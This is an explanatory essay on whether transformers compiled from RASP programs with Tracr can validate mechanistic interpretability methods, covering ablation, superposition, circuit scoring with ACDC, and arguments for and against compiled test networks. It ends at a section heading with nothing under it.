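# How compiled transformers differ from trained ones, and whether they can validate interpretability methods

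## What a compiled transformer is and why researchers test methods on it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithm a neural network runs by examining its weights and internal activity. It mainly studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers normally get their weights from training, in which a procedure called gradient descent adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good, without anyone deciding which algorithm the network should use. A compiled transformer has the same architecture, but a program translates source code directly into its weights, without training. Whoever wrote the source code therefore knows which algorithm the network runs.

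Researchers build such networks because interpretability methods are hard to check. A typical method takes a trained network and a task and returns a circuit, the small part of the network that supposedly performs the task. Nobody knows the true circuit, so researchers can't compare the result with it. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that any procedure for checking circuits must itself be tested on networks where researchers can already tell a true circuit from a false one.

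A part of a network that reproduces the output of the whole is not necessarily the part responsible for that output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), then searched its possible subnetworks. Many different subnetworks computed the function perfectly on their own, and for any one of these, several incompatible accounts of what its neurons were doing fitted equally well.

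Circuits worked out by hand offer a partial substitute. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used several as answer keys, including some from the language model GPT-2 Small, but warned that these circuits probably included unnecessary connections and missed important ones. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) still know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

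### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a language model and single letters in the example below. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions in the sequence and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing its vector through a row of neurons with a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

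A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is an x". The term has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and settle only loosely on one, but they do commit to the view that networks represent features as directions. When a feature is present, the network adds a multiple of that feature's direction to the vector, and a later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that direction.

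Researchers define circuits by treating the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one component to a later one if the output of the first can reach the input of the second through the residual stream. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a set of these nodes and edges, and researchers try to find the set that carries out a given task. The search space is large even in small models. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small.

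### A compiled model, step by step

Most compiled transformers in this literature come from Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023. It takes a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. Tracr turns operations that change each element of a sequence separately into MLP layers, and operations that select positions and average over them into attention heads.

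The standard example is a program called frac_prevs, which computes the fraction of tokens up to and including each position that are "x". The first of its three lines creates is_x, which is 1 for every "x" token and 0 for every other token. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages is_x over the selected positions.

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the inputs, mostly in one-hot form. Each possible token has its own dimension, which is 1 where that token occurs and 0 elsewhere, and each position in the sequence has its own dimension too. The twelve also include one that is always 1 and one for a marker that opens every sequence. The other two dimensions hold is_x and the answer.

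Suppose the input is "x a c x". At the second position, the network starts with a 1 in the dimension for "a", a 1 in the dimension for that position, and the constant. The first attention layer adds nothing here. The MLP layer after it looks up each token and writes is_x. One attention head in the next layer averages is_x over the positions up to the current one. It scales its scores up so much that the selected positions get almost equal weight and the others almost none. The final MLP layer also adds nothing, and the network reads its output from the answer dimension.

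| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, from the MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions in the head's average | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Answer, from the head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

That is the whole algorithm, so researchers can check a method's results against it. The results should show that the token information goes to the MLP layer, that is_x goes from there to the head, that the head also needs the positions, and that the output comes from the head. They should leave out the two idle layers.

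A compiler can also produce two networks that behave identically but work differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One program applies a single joint rule to the pair. The other computes "the previous token is a" and "the current token is b" separately, then combines them. The two compiled networks agree at all 98 positions in the 30 sequences of one to four letters from the alphabet {a, b}. Their outputs on these sequences therefore can't distinguish them, but researchers know how each network works from the program used to compile it.

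### Switching components off

Most circuit-finding methods work by ablation, which means they replace a component's output with something else and see how the network's answer changes. Three kinds of replacement are common. We can see how they differ by applying them to the MLP layer in frac_prevs that writes is_x, again with "x a c x" as the input.

Zero ablation replaces the layer's output with zeros, and the network outputs 0 at every position. Mean ablation uses the layer's average output over a collection of inputs. If a quarter of the tokens in the collection are "x", the network outputs 1/4 at every position. Resample ablation uses the layer's output on another input. If that input is "a x c c", is_x becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, and the network outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. This is the correct output for "a x c c", so all the token information that the output depends on must pass through this layer.

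Resample ablation is also called interchange intervention. Gupta and colleagues define it as running the network on a base input while replacing the chosen component's value with the one it has on a source input. Many researchers prefer this to replacing the value with zero or an average, which the component may never produce in normal operation.

However, the choice of source input matters a lot. In frac_prevs, the attention head's pattern depends only on the positions, which are the same in any two sequences of equal length. Swapping position information between two such inputs changes nothing, so the connections that carry it appear useless. Conmy and colleagues had this problem with compiled models, and had to randomise the position information in the source input before their method could find those connections.

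### Three features in two dimensions

In frac_prevs, every quantity has its own dimension. A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

A network can represent three features, A, B and C, in only two dimensions by giving each a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two. If only A is on, with value 1, the network's vector is A's direction. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction. Reading A gives 1, but reading B or C gives -0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, although both are off. This unwanted signal is called interference. In this case it is harmless, because a ReLU after the reading turns -0.5 into 0 and leaves all three features with the correct values.

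The readouts become inaccurate when more than one feature is on. If A and B are both on, the vector is the sum of their directions, and the readout for each is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are on, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no later layer can recover anything from it.

Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each is on for 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are on together for only about 0.03 per cent. Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements can arise from training alone. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a vector of learned offsets. The networks had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were often on, the networks kept only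 the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, they kept all five and spread them out as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the triangle described above is the best solution.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the toy network to test a method for splitting up a network's weights, because the correct split is clear in advance. There should be one piece for each feature, containing that feature's column of W.

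The compiled model has no superposition. The directions for is_x and the answer are at right angles, so their dot product is 0. At the last position of "x a c x", is_x is 1 and the answer is 1/2, and a layer can read either value exactly. With superposition, each reading would include some interference from the other value. Perfect separation is one of several ways compiled weights differ from learned ones, and critics of compiled models emphasize it.

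### Scoring a method against a known circuit

When researchers know the circuit, they can check a method by counting which edges in the network's graph it reports correctly and incorrectly. The true positive rate is the share of the circuit's edges that the method reports. The false positive rate is the share of edges outside the circuit that it reports. Suppose a network has 50 edges, 10 of which form the circuit, and a method reports 12 edges, 9 of them correct. Its true positive rate is 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent, and its false positive rate is 3 out of 40, or 7.5 per cent.

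These two numbers depend on how strict the method is, which most methods let researchers adjust. ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and permanently deleting it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold shrinks the result from nearly the whole graph to very few edges. Researchers therefore run the method at many thresholds and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The score is the area under this curve, often written AUROC. An area of 1 means that some threshold separates the circuit from everything else without error, while random guessing gives about 0.5. Researchers still use this measure regularly. Tan and colleagues, for example, report a median of 0.946 for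 their method on 16 networks with known circuits.

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC on frac_prevs, whose circuit has ten edges in their version of the graph. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.000. When they replaced the zeros with activations from other inputs, the area fell to 0.679. The network and its circuit were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the method's settings. On a trained network, the two runs would have produced two different circuits, with no way to tell which was right.

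In that situation researchers usually fall back on faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit preserves the network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. In the version Mueller and colleagues use, a circuit scores 0 if it does no better than a network with every component ablated, and 1 if it matches the full network. Faithfulness can be measured without knowing the true circuit, but it can mislead. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic methods had found in pretrained language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the network's answers on fresh inputs. They attribute this partly to ablation itself, which alters the inputs to the remaining components, and some circuits happen to tolerate this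 better than others. They also took the known circuits of small networks and replaced some of the true components with others. In some comparisons the altered circuit scored higher than the true one, even though it reproduced much less of the network's behaviour.

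## The case that compiled models are too clean to validate a method

Testing a method on a known circuit is useful only if the method can also find circuits nobody knows yet. Gupta and colleagues doubt that success on compiled transformers carries over to trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, none of its features are in superposition, and it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. They call this a "very concrete threat to the validity of any evaluation" that relies on such networks. Every circuit-finding method has built-in assumptions, such as how small a circuit should be or how large an effect must be to count as real. Gupta and colleagues worry that researchers who adjust these assumptions on compiled networks may adjust them wrongly for trained ones.

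Lindner and colleagues, who built Tracr, largely agree. An appendix to their paper lists how Tracr's networks differ from real ones and warns that interpretability tools might exploit the differences. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that features and algorithms found in Tracr's networks may not generalise to trained ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) says the concern remains, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues share it in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Most of these papers state the concern without testing it, so the case depends on the details of how Tracr builds a network.

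### A private place for every variable

Tracr first works out which values each variable in the program can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It then gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and reserves it from the first layer to the last, even if only one layer uses the variable. A numerical variable such as is_x needs only one dimension, but a one-hot variable needs one per value. If a program combines two ten-valued variables into a pair, the pair alone takes 100 dimensions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the resulting residual stream is much wider than in actual transformers.

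These dimensions are also the coordinate axes, so each number in the vector has a single meaning, and a method that reads one coordinate at a time will do well. Suppose is_x is 1 and the answer is 1/2, as at the last position of "x a c x". If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become about 0.35 and 1.06. Later layers could undo the rotation and compute the same result, but neither coordinate now equals either variable. The coordinate-reading method and a method that searches for the right direction both succeed on the original network, but only the second works on the rotated one.

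Tracr reserves a subspace for each variable across all layers, so a method that finds a variable in one layer can also look for it in the same place in every other layer. Lindner and colleagues expect real networks to reuse dimensions for several features. In such a network, the same direction could represent something else a few layers later.

Compiled networks have no superposition for a method to undo. The most common method for undoing it is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a compiled network the correct dictionary is the list of coordinate axes, so a procedure that returns its input unchanged gets it right. A good autoencoder could score worse than that procedure. Once frac_prevs has computed is_x, that variable is 1 exactly where the token dimension for "x" is 1. An autoencoder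 trained to use as few directions as possible would merge the two into one and be penalized, because the program lists them separately. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to measure superposition, trained matrices to compress two compiled networks into fewer dimensions, one that reverses sequences and one that sorts them.

### Lookup tables, switches and missing normalisation

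Tracr builds its MLP layers from hand-written templates. For categorical inputs and outputs, the layer is a lookup table. With two inputs, the first half of the layer encodes every possible pair of values and the second half looks up the output for that pair. For numerical inputs and outputs, the first half sorts the input into buckets placed around the known possible values, and the second half assigns an output to each bucket. Each neuron therefore has one narrow function, so a method that labels neurons one at a time looks sound. The same method would have difficulty with a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features.

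Lookup tables can also make a reasonable method look bad, because they handle unfamiliar inputs abruptly. Suppose a variable has four equally common values. Mean ablation replaces its one-hot vector with 1/4 in each of four dimensions, which never happens in normal operation. A neuron can detect a pair of values by computing ReLU(a + b - 1), where a and b are the one-hot entries for the two values. It outputs 1 only if both entries are 1. If we mean-ablate two such variables, every pair neuron outputs ReLU(1/4 + 1/4 - 1) = 0 instead of the average output the researcher wanted.

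An attention head in a compiled network puts almost all its weight on the positions its program selects. A RASP program either selects a position or doesn't, so Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1 and the others 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. The head turns these scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1. An unselected position therefore gets e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, times the weight of a selected one. Without the factor of 100, it would get 0.37 times the weight of a selected one, and the head in frac_prevs would output about 0.41 instead of 1/3 at the third position of "x a c x", ignoring the marker that opens the sequence.

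With such sharp attention, a method can treat a head's pattern as a list of the positions it reads. Trained heads can divide their weight in any proportion, so a list can leave out part of what they do. Gradient methods, by contrast, may miss a connection in a compiled model that they would have found in a trained head with softer attention. They estimate a component's importance from how the output responds to tiny changes. When a compiled head selects a single position, as it must whenever it moves categorical values, that position already has practically all the weight, so tiny changes to the attention scores have almost no effect and the gradient through them is close to zero. A larger change that moved the selection to another position could change the output completely.

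Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a step in most trained transformers that rescales the vector at each position to a standard size before a layer reads it. A simplified version divides the vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If we ablate the second entry by setting it to zero, the vector is (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0). The first entry is now 1 instead of 0.6, although we only ablated the second. Ablation routinely has this side effect in trained transformers, but testing a method on a compiled network doesn't show whether the method can cope with it. Layer normalisation also makes exact analysis harder. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) shows how to translate a trained transformer of the GPT-2 type into an equivalent RASP-like program, but the proof has to assume that layer normalisation acts linearly.

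### Nothing in the network except the circuit

Each compiled network runs one program and usually has only one or two attention heads. Gupta and colleagues used up to four in their own networks so that some heads could lie outside the circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes the compiled architecture as minimal, with only the components the program needs. The exceptions are idle layers, like the two in frac_prevs, which output exactly zero and exist because attention and MLP layers have to alternate.

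Even a very crude method, such as listing every component whose output is ever nonzero, would pass a test on such a network. In frac_prevs, it would list the MLP layer that writes is_x and the head that averages it, which are the right components. This works without any information about the task because every active component contributes to the network's only task. In a language model, which uses the same components for many tasks, the method would list nearly everything.

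The zeros in compiled models also make zero ablation look more reliable than it is. Setting an idle compiled layer to zero changes nothing, since its output was already zero. A component in a trained network may add the same vector on every input, and later layers can come to depend on it. Gupta and colleagues saw this in their semi-synthetic networks, which they trained by gradient descent to follow compiled circuits. In one network, at least half of the components outside the circuit changed the answer on 75 per cent or more of inputs when set to zero. Replacing their outputs with those from another input had practically no effect. Gupta and colleagues said this might mean that their circuits are not entirely true, but that it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. Testing an idle compiled layer could not have shown this difference between the two kinds of ablation,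 because neither changes the answer.

Compiled networks have no backup components either. If two heads do the same job and either one is enough, removing one at a time has no effect, so a method that scores each head separately would discard both. Researchers can't discover this flaw by testing the method on a network where each selection in the program has exactly one head. Lindner and colleagues chose not to have Tracr rewrite compound selections automatically, partly because doing so would have broken this one-to-one match between selections and heads.

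### Two methods that did well on compiled networks

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) describes a method that depends on the tidiness of compiled weights. Thurnherr and Riesen trained a transformer to recover RASP programs directly from the weights of other transformers, using about 533,000 random programs compiled with Tracr as training data. On 1,000 new programs, 73 per cent of the decompiler's answers behaved the same as the original program, and 26 per cent matched it exactly. Thurnherr and Riesen attribute these results to the simple form of Tracr's weights. They list the dense, unstructured weights produced by gradient descent among the obstacles to any practical use.

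ACDC is a less obvious case, because its designers meant it for trained networks. Conmy and colleagues tested it on two compiled networks and on three tasks in trained language models, for which researchers had worked out circuits by hand. In the docstring task, a small model fills in variable names in the documentation of a Python function. The other two tasks use GPT-2 Small. In Greater-Than, it completes a span of years with a later year, and in indirect object identification (IOI), it completes sentences such as "When Ann and Bob met, Ann gave a book to" with the right name. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each; guessing would score about 0.5. ACDC judged each deletion by its effect on a task-specific metric.

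| Task | Network | Zero ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" tokens | Compiled | 1.000 | 0.679 |
| Reversing a list | Compiled | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Docstring | Trained | 0.929 | 0.972 |
| Greater-Than | Trained | 0.491 | 0.461 |
| IOI | Trained | 0.447 | 0.589 |

Anyone who used the compiled networks to choose a type of ablation would choose zero ablation. But with zero ablation, ACDC does no better than guessing on two of the three trained tasks. Conmy and colleagues also ran the trained tasks with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a more general measure of how much the output changes. With this measure, resample ablation scored higher than zero ablation on all three tasks, with 0.869 against 0.539 on IOI.

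Part of this contrast comes from the answer key, although the contrast fits what the critics predict. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that the key for frac_prevs includes the edge from the input to the attention head. This edge carries only position information, which zero ablation destroys and resample ablation leaves unchanged, so the edge matters only under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues drew up new keys containing only the edges needed under resample ablation, ACDC and two rival methods recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. The compiled networks' low scores in the table's last column therefore reflect a mismatch between the key and the ablation more than a weakness in ACDC. The mismatch also shows that the correct circuit depends on the choice of ablation, even for a compiled network.

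After the correction, critics can still argue that the compiled networks can't show which method is best, because all three get a perfect score despite working quite differently. ACDC deletes edges one by one, the second method learns by gradient descent which edges to switch off, and the third estimates importance from gradients. On the trained tasks, with resample ablation and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Conmy and colleagues' versions of the same methods scored between 0.693 and 0.982, and ACDC came first each time. However, the hand-made circuits behind those scores may be wrong.

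### Different weights, different representations, different algorithms

Critics who call compiled networks unrealistic can mean that their weights look different from those of trained networks, that they represent variables differently, or that they run a different kind of algorithm. A network can be realistic in one of these respects and not in the others.

Weights are the easiest to compare. Gupta and colleagues plot them for one task, and the compiled weights have a very different distribution from the trained ones. This difference matters a great deal for a method that reads weights, like Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler, but much less for ablation. If we rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every layer to match, most of the zeros disappear from the weights that read from it and write to it, but swapping a head's output between two inputs still has exactly the same effect. So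 denser weights alone wouldn't make the network a harder test for a method that ablates whole heads.

The representation is how the network stores its variables. The same program could store a position as a one-hot vector or as a single number, and could give two variables separate axes or overlapping directions, without changing the steps of the computation. Sparse autoencoders depend on the representation, and so do probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to see where it stores a variable.

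The most fundamental differences are in the algorithm. A RASP program turns an input sequence into one definite output sequence, using attention that either selects a position or ignores it, whereas a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Lindner and colleagues point out that a language model's circuits often consist of components that make some tokens more likely and others less likely, which RASP can't express. For example, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small includes "negative" heads that lower the score of the correct name. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, it didn't find these heads at any threshold. A test on RASP programs would be unlikely to expose this failure, since a program that computes one definite answer doesn't need a component that counteracts it.

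Even when a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on the task may compute it differently. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* stresses that theory shows only that transformers can carry out RASP-like computations, not whether trained ones do so in a way people can follow. Gail Weiss and colleagues, who designed RASP, compared the attention patterns in their programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity varied, and the patterns for reversing a sequence matched only in part. Trained networks may also lack the sharply bounded circuit for each task that compiled ones have. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that published circuits don't strictly meet idealised criteria for a circuit, although they are far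 from random collections of components.

The benchmark that Tan and colleagues use consists largely of networks trained to follow compiled circuits. Training makes their weights more like those of ordinary networks, but the circuits still come from RASP programs, so the algorithms aren't necessarily more realistic.

### What a better compiler could repair

Lindner and colleagues think a more sophisticated compiler could remove most of the differences they list. Rotating the residual stream would stop features from lining up with the coordinate axes, and compressing it would force variables to share space. Researchers could train the layers separately and assemble them, instead of writing each layer's weights by hand. Tracr assigns operations to layers using rules of thumb that sometimes produce more layers than necessary, and a proper optimisation procedure could replace these rules. RASP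 could also allow graded attention and perhaps probabilistic computation.

Some of these repairs fix less than they seem to. Gupta and colleagues argue that linear compression of the residual stream leaves the network's structure unchanged, so components that were entirely zero stay zero. They acknowledge that their own semi-synthetic networks still contain only one circuit each, and suggest training networks with many circuits.

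Lindner and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation that compiled networks will always be simpler than real ones. They don't expect anyone to compile a full language model, and they expect compiled networks to remain easier to interpret and to fit more neatly into existing ways of thinking about transformers. This is because somebody has to write the program first, so the network can contain only mechanisms that people have already thought of. Better compilation can make such mechanisms harder to recognize, but it can't add the ones nobody has imagined, which are the ones researchers most need their methods to find.

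Lindner and colleagues conclude that passing a test on compiled networks is a minimum requirement, not a full validation. But they also mention that some methods might rely on properties that trained networks have and compiled ones lack. A sparse autoencoder that merges is_x with the token dimension for "x" would be an example of such a method. If such methods exist, the test is unreliable even as a minimum requirement, because a method could fail on a compiled network and still work on a trained one.

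## The case that a clean model is still a useful first test

Defenders of compiled models mostly accept these differences from trained networks but still consider the models a useful first test. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever looking through it at a known shape. If a printed letter looks blurred through the lens, the lens is bad. Similarly, a method that fails on a compiled model is flawed, though one that succeeds may still fail on a trained network.

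They give probes as an example of a method that needs this kind of calibration. If a probe can predict a variable from a layer's activations, researchers often conclude that the network represents the variable there. In frac_prevs, a probe could detect "x" tokens perfectly from the input alone, before the MLP layer computes is_x, because the token dimension for "x" already holds that information. A researcher who concluded from the probe's success that the network had already computed is_x would be wrong, and the mistake is easy to see in a compiled network.

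Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, because compiled weights are sparser and simpler than any that gradient descent is likely to produce. On this view, failure on a compiled model is strong evidence against a method, but success mostly justifies a harder test, since it doesn't show that the method will work on trained models.

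### How much a pass and a failure are worth

Some made-up numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose researchers test 200 methods on a compiled network. 100 are sound, meaning they give correct answers on trained networks, and 100 are not. The test is easy, so 95 of the sound methods pass, but so do 80 of the unsound ones.

Of the 175 methods that pass, 95 are sound, so a pass raises our confidence in a method only from 50 to about 54 per cent. Of the 25 that fail, only 5 are sound, so a failure lowers our confidence to 20 per cent. But only one method in eight fails, so the test usually changes our confidence little.

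The result depends entirely on the two pass rates, as the table shows. Each row starts from 50 per cent confidence.

| Sound methods that pass | Unsound methods that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |

The second row could describe a test for programming errors. Code that reads the wrong layer or mixes up two positions will usually give wrong answers even on a very simple network, so a pass is more informative. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining what transformers do, uses manually constructed models this way, running sanity checks on them alongside ordinary unit tests of the code.

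The argument assumes that sound methods nearly always pass, and the last two rows show what happens when they don't. Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack. A sparse autoencoder that correctly merges is_x with the token dimension for "x" would get a lower score for doing so. A gradient method could miss a connection only because compiled attention is so sharp. If enough sound methods fail for such reasons, the test becomes worthless, as in the third row, or misleading, as in the fourth, where a method that fails is more likely to be sound than one that passes.

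Defenders can reply that researchers can usually trace a method's wrong answer to its cause, because they know what every weight in the compiled network is for. If the cause is a quirk of the compiler, they can discount the failure. This makes the test more useful for diagnosing failures than for simply accepting or rejecting methods.

### What tests on compiled networks have turned up

ACDC is the best-known method to have passed this test. With zero ablation, it recovered both compiled circuits that Conmy and colleagues tried, the 10-edge circuit of frac_prevs and a 15-edge circuit that reverses a list. On a finer graph that split the networks into single neurons and single dimensions of the residual stream, it again returned only parts that the program uses.

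They report that ACDC succeeded at any threshold above zero, which shows how easy the test was. An edge that a compiled network doesn't need has no effect on the output, so even a tiny threshold removes it. In GPT-2 Small, the results depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.0575, ACDC found nine attention heads for the IOI task, all in the 26-head circuit that researchers had worked out by hand, but it missed the negative heads. At about 0.004, it found negative heads too, but also many undocumented heads. The compiled results could not have helped researchers choose between these thresholds.

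The same experiments revealed more about a rival method, subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to switch off. With zero ablation, it identified the components of both compiled circuits perfectly, but it scored only 0.829 and 0.801 when Conmy and colleagues graded it on edges. Miller and colleagues point to how its answers were converted into edges, which was by including every edge between two components that the method kept.

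In frac_prevs, the parts that matter are the input, one MLP layer, one head and the output. If we ignore the head's separate query, key and value inputs, six edges connect these four parts. Two of them, from the input straight to the output and from the MLP layer straight to the output, carry nothing that the output uses. A method that picks the right four parts and then adds every edge between them will wrongly include those two. Miller and colleagues changed subnetwork probing to learn which edges to switch off, rather than which parts. On a language model, a low score for including wrong edges could just as well have come from errors in a hand-made answer key.

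### An ambiguity about what a circuit is

The most instructive result is that the correct circuit for frac_prevs depends on the kind of ablation, because one edge carries only position information. In the simplified graph, this circuit has four edges under zero ablation and three under resample ablation, although the weights, program and inputs are the same.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of inputs alone doesn't define a best circuit. Researchers also have to say how they ablate and how they measure the effect, because these choices partly determine the task. For frac_prevs, the four-edge circuit is correct if researchers count working out the positions as part of the task, and the three-edge circuit is correct if they treat the positions as given.

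The same choice comes up in language models. GPT-2 Small has to work out that the next word in an IOI sentence should be a name, and then which name. Zero ablation can destroy both kinds of information. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves what they have in common, including that a name comes next, so it isolates the choice between names. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for those who want only the choice of name.

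In GPT-2 Small, Miller and colleagues could see that the ablation method mattered, but they had no known correct circuit to check against. The researchers who found the IOI circuit had ablated whole components outside it and reported that it preserved 87 per cent of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. In the compiled network, they could trace a similar disagreement to a single edge and explain it. This is good evidence that the ambiguity is real, since it appears even in a network without superposition or redundancy, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in any particular language model.

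### Checking the checks

Researchers can also use compiled networks to check whether a standard of proof is too strict. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes three demanding statistical tests of a circuit. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is still statistically related to the full model's. The minimality test removes one edge at a time and compares the effect with that of removing a randomly added edge. A circuit passes a test unless the data give significant evidence against it.

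The circuits of both compiled networks passed all three tests. Of four published circuits in trained models, one for continuing repeated text passed two of the tests, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. The compiled networks show that a circuit can pass such strict tests, which a sceptic could otherwise doubt. They serve as a positive control, like a sample known to contain the substance a chemical test is meant to detect.

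Compiled networks are a limited positive control, though. The results show that some circuits can meet the standard, but not whether the trained circuits failed because researchers had described them badly or because trained networks don't have circuits this self-contained. For example, if a trained network has backup components that take over when the circuit is removed, even a correct account of the circuit could fail the independence test.

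### When every method passes

ACDC and its two rivals all recover the two compiled circuits perfectly when the answer keys match the ablation, so these circuits can't rank the three methods. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fourth method that also recovers both perfectly. Edge Pruning gives every edge an adjustable weight that mixes its normal value with its value on an altered input. It trains all the weights together while pushing as many edges as possible to switch off, then rounds each weight to on or off.

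On GPT-2 Small, the methods performed very differently. For a version of IOI with many sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method did, at the same faithfulness. Researchers who want test networks on which methods score differently have turned to semi-synthetic ones.

Another option is to compile many more programs. Two networks are a small sample, and RASP is slow to write by hand because programmers must express familiar algorithms in unfamiliar ways. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore tried to have language models write the programs. They chose 121 simple tasks, such as replacing each element of a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. A version of GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 49 of them, and the researchers wrote the rest. They kept 20 programs as examples for the prompt and tested several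 models on the other 101 tasks. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 57, mostly easy ones, with up to five attempts at each, but it solved 96 per cent of the same tasks in Python. These models date from 2024, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected later ones to do better.

A mistake in a program or its compilation would make the answer key wrong, so every program had to pass five checks. These included comparing the program's output with that of an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, and running the compiled transformer on the same inputs. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43. The largest transformers have 2.7 million parameters.

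How much these extra programs help depends on why unsound methods pass. If the result on each program is independent of the others, then at the pass rates from the first example, 95 and 80 per cent, a sound method passes ten programs in a row about 60 per cent of the time and an unsound one about 11 per cent. Ten passes would then raise our confidence that a method is sound from 50 to about 85 per cent. But an unsound method that passes because every variable has its own axis will pass on all 121 programs. If methods always pass or fail on all programs together, 121 passes give no more evidence than one, and our confidence stays at 54 per cent. A larger collection can expose a method that works only on short programs or on particular operations, but not one that relies on the tidy structure all the networks share.

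This is also why defenders of compiled networks disagree about how to use them. Lindner and colleagues offer them for both developing and evaluating interpretability tools. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend their collection only for testing, because it is small and its weights differ so much from trained ones. Their caution seems right, because an unsound method is more likely to pass if a researcher keeps adjusting it until it does. If that probability rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the same as for sound methods, a pass is no longer evidence that a method is sound.

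### A first test that sparse autoencoders fail

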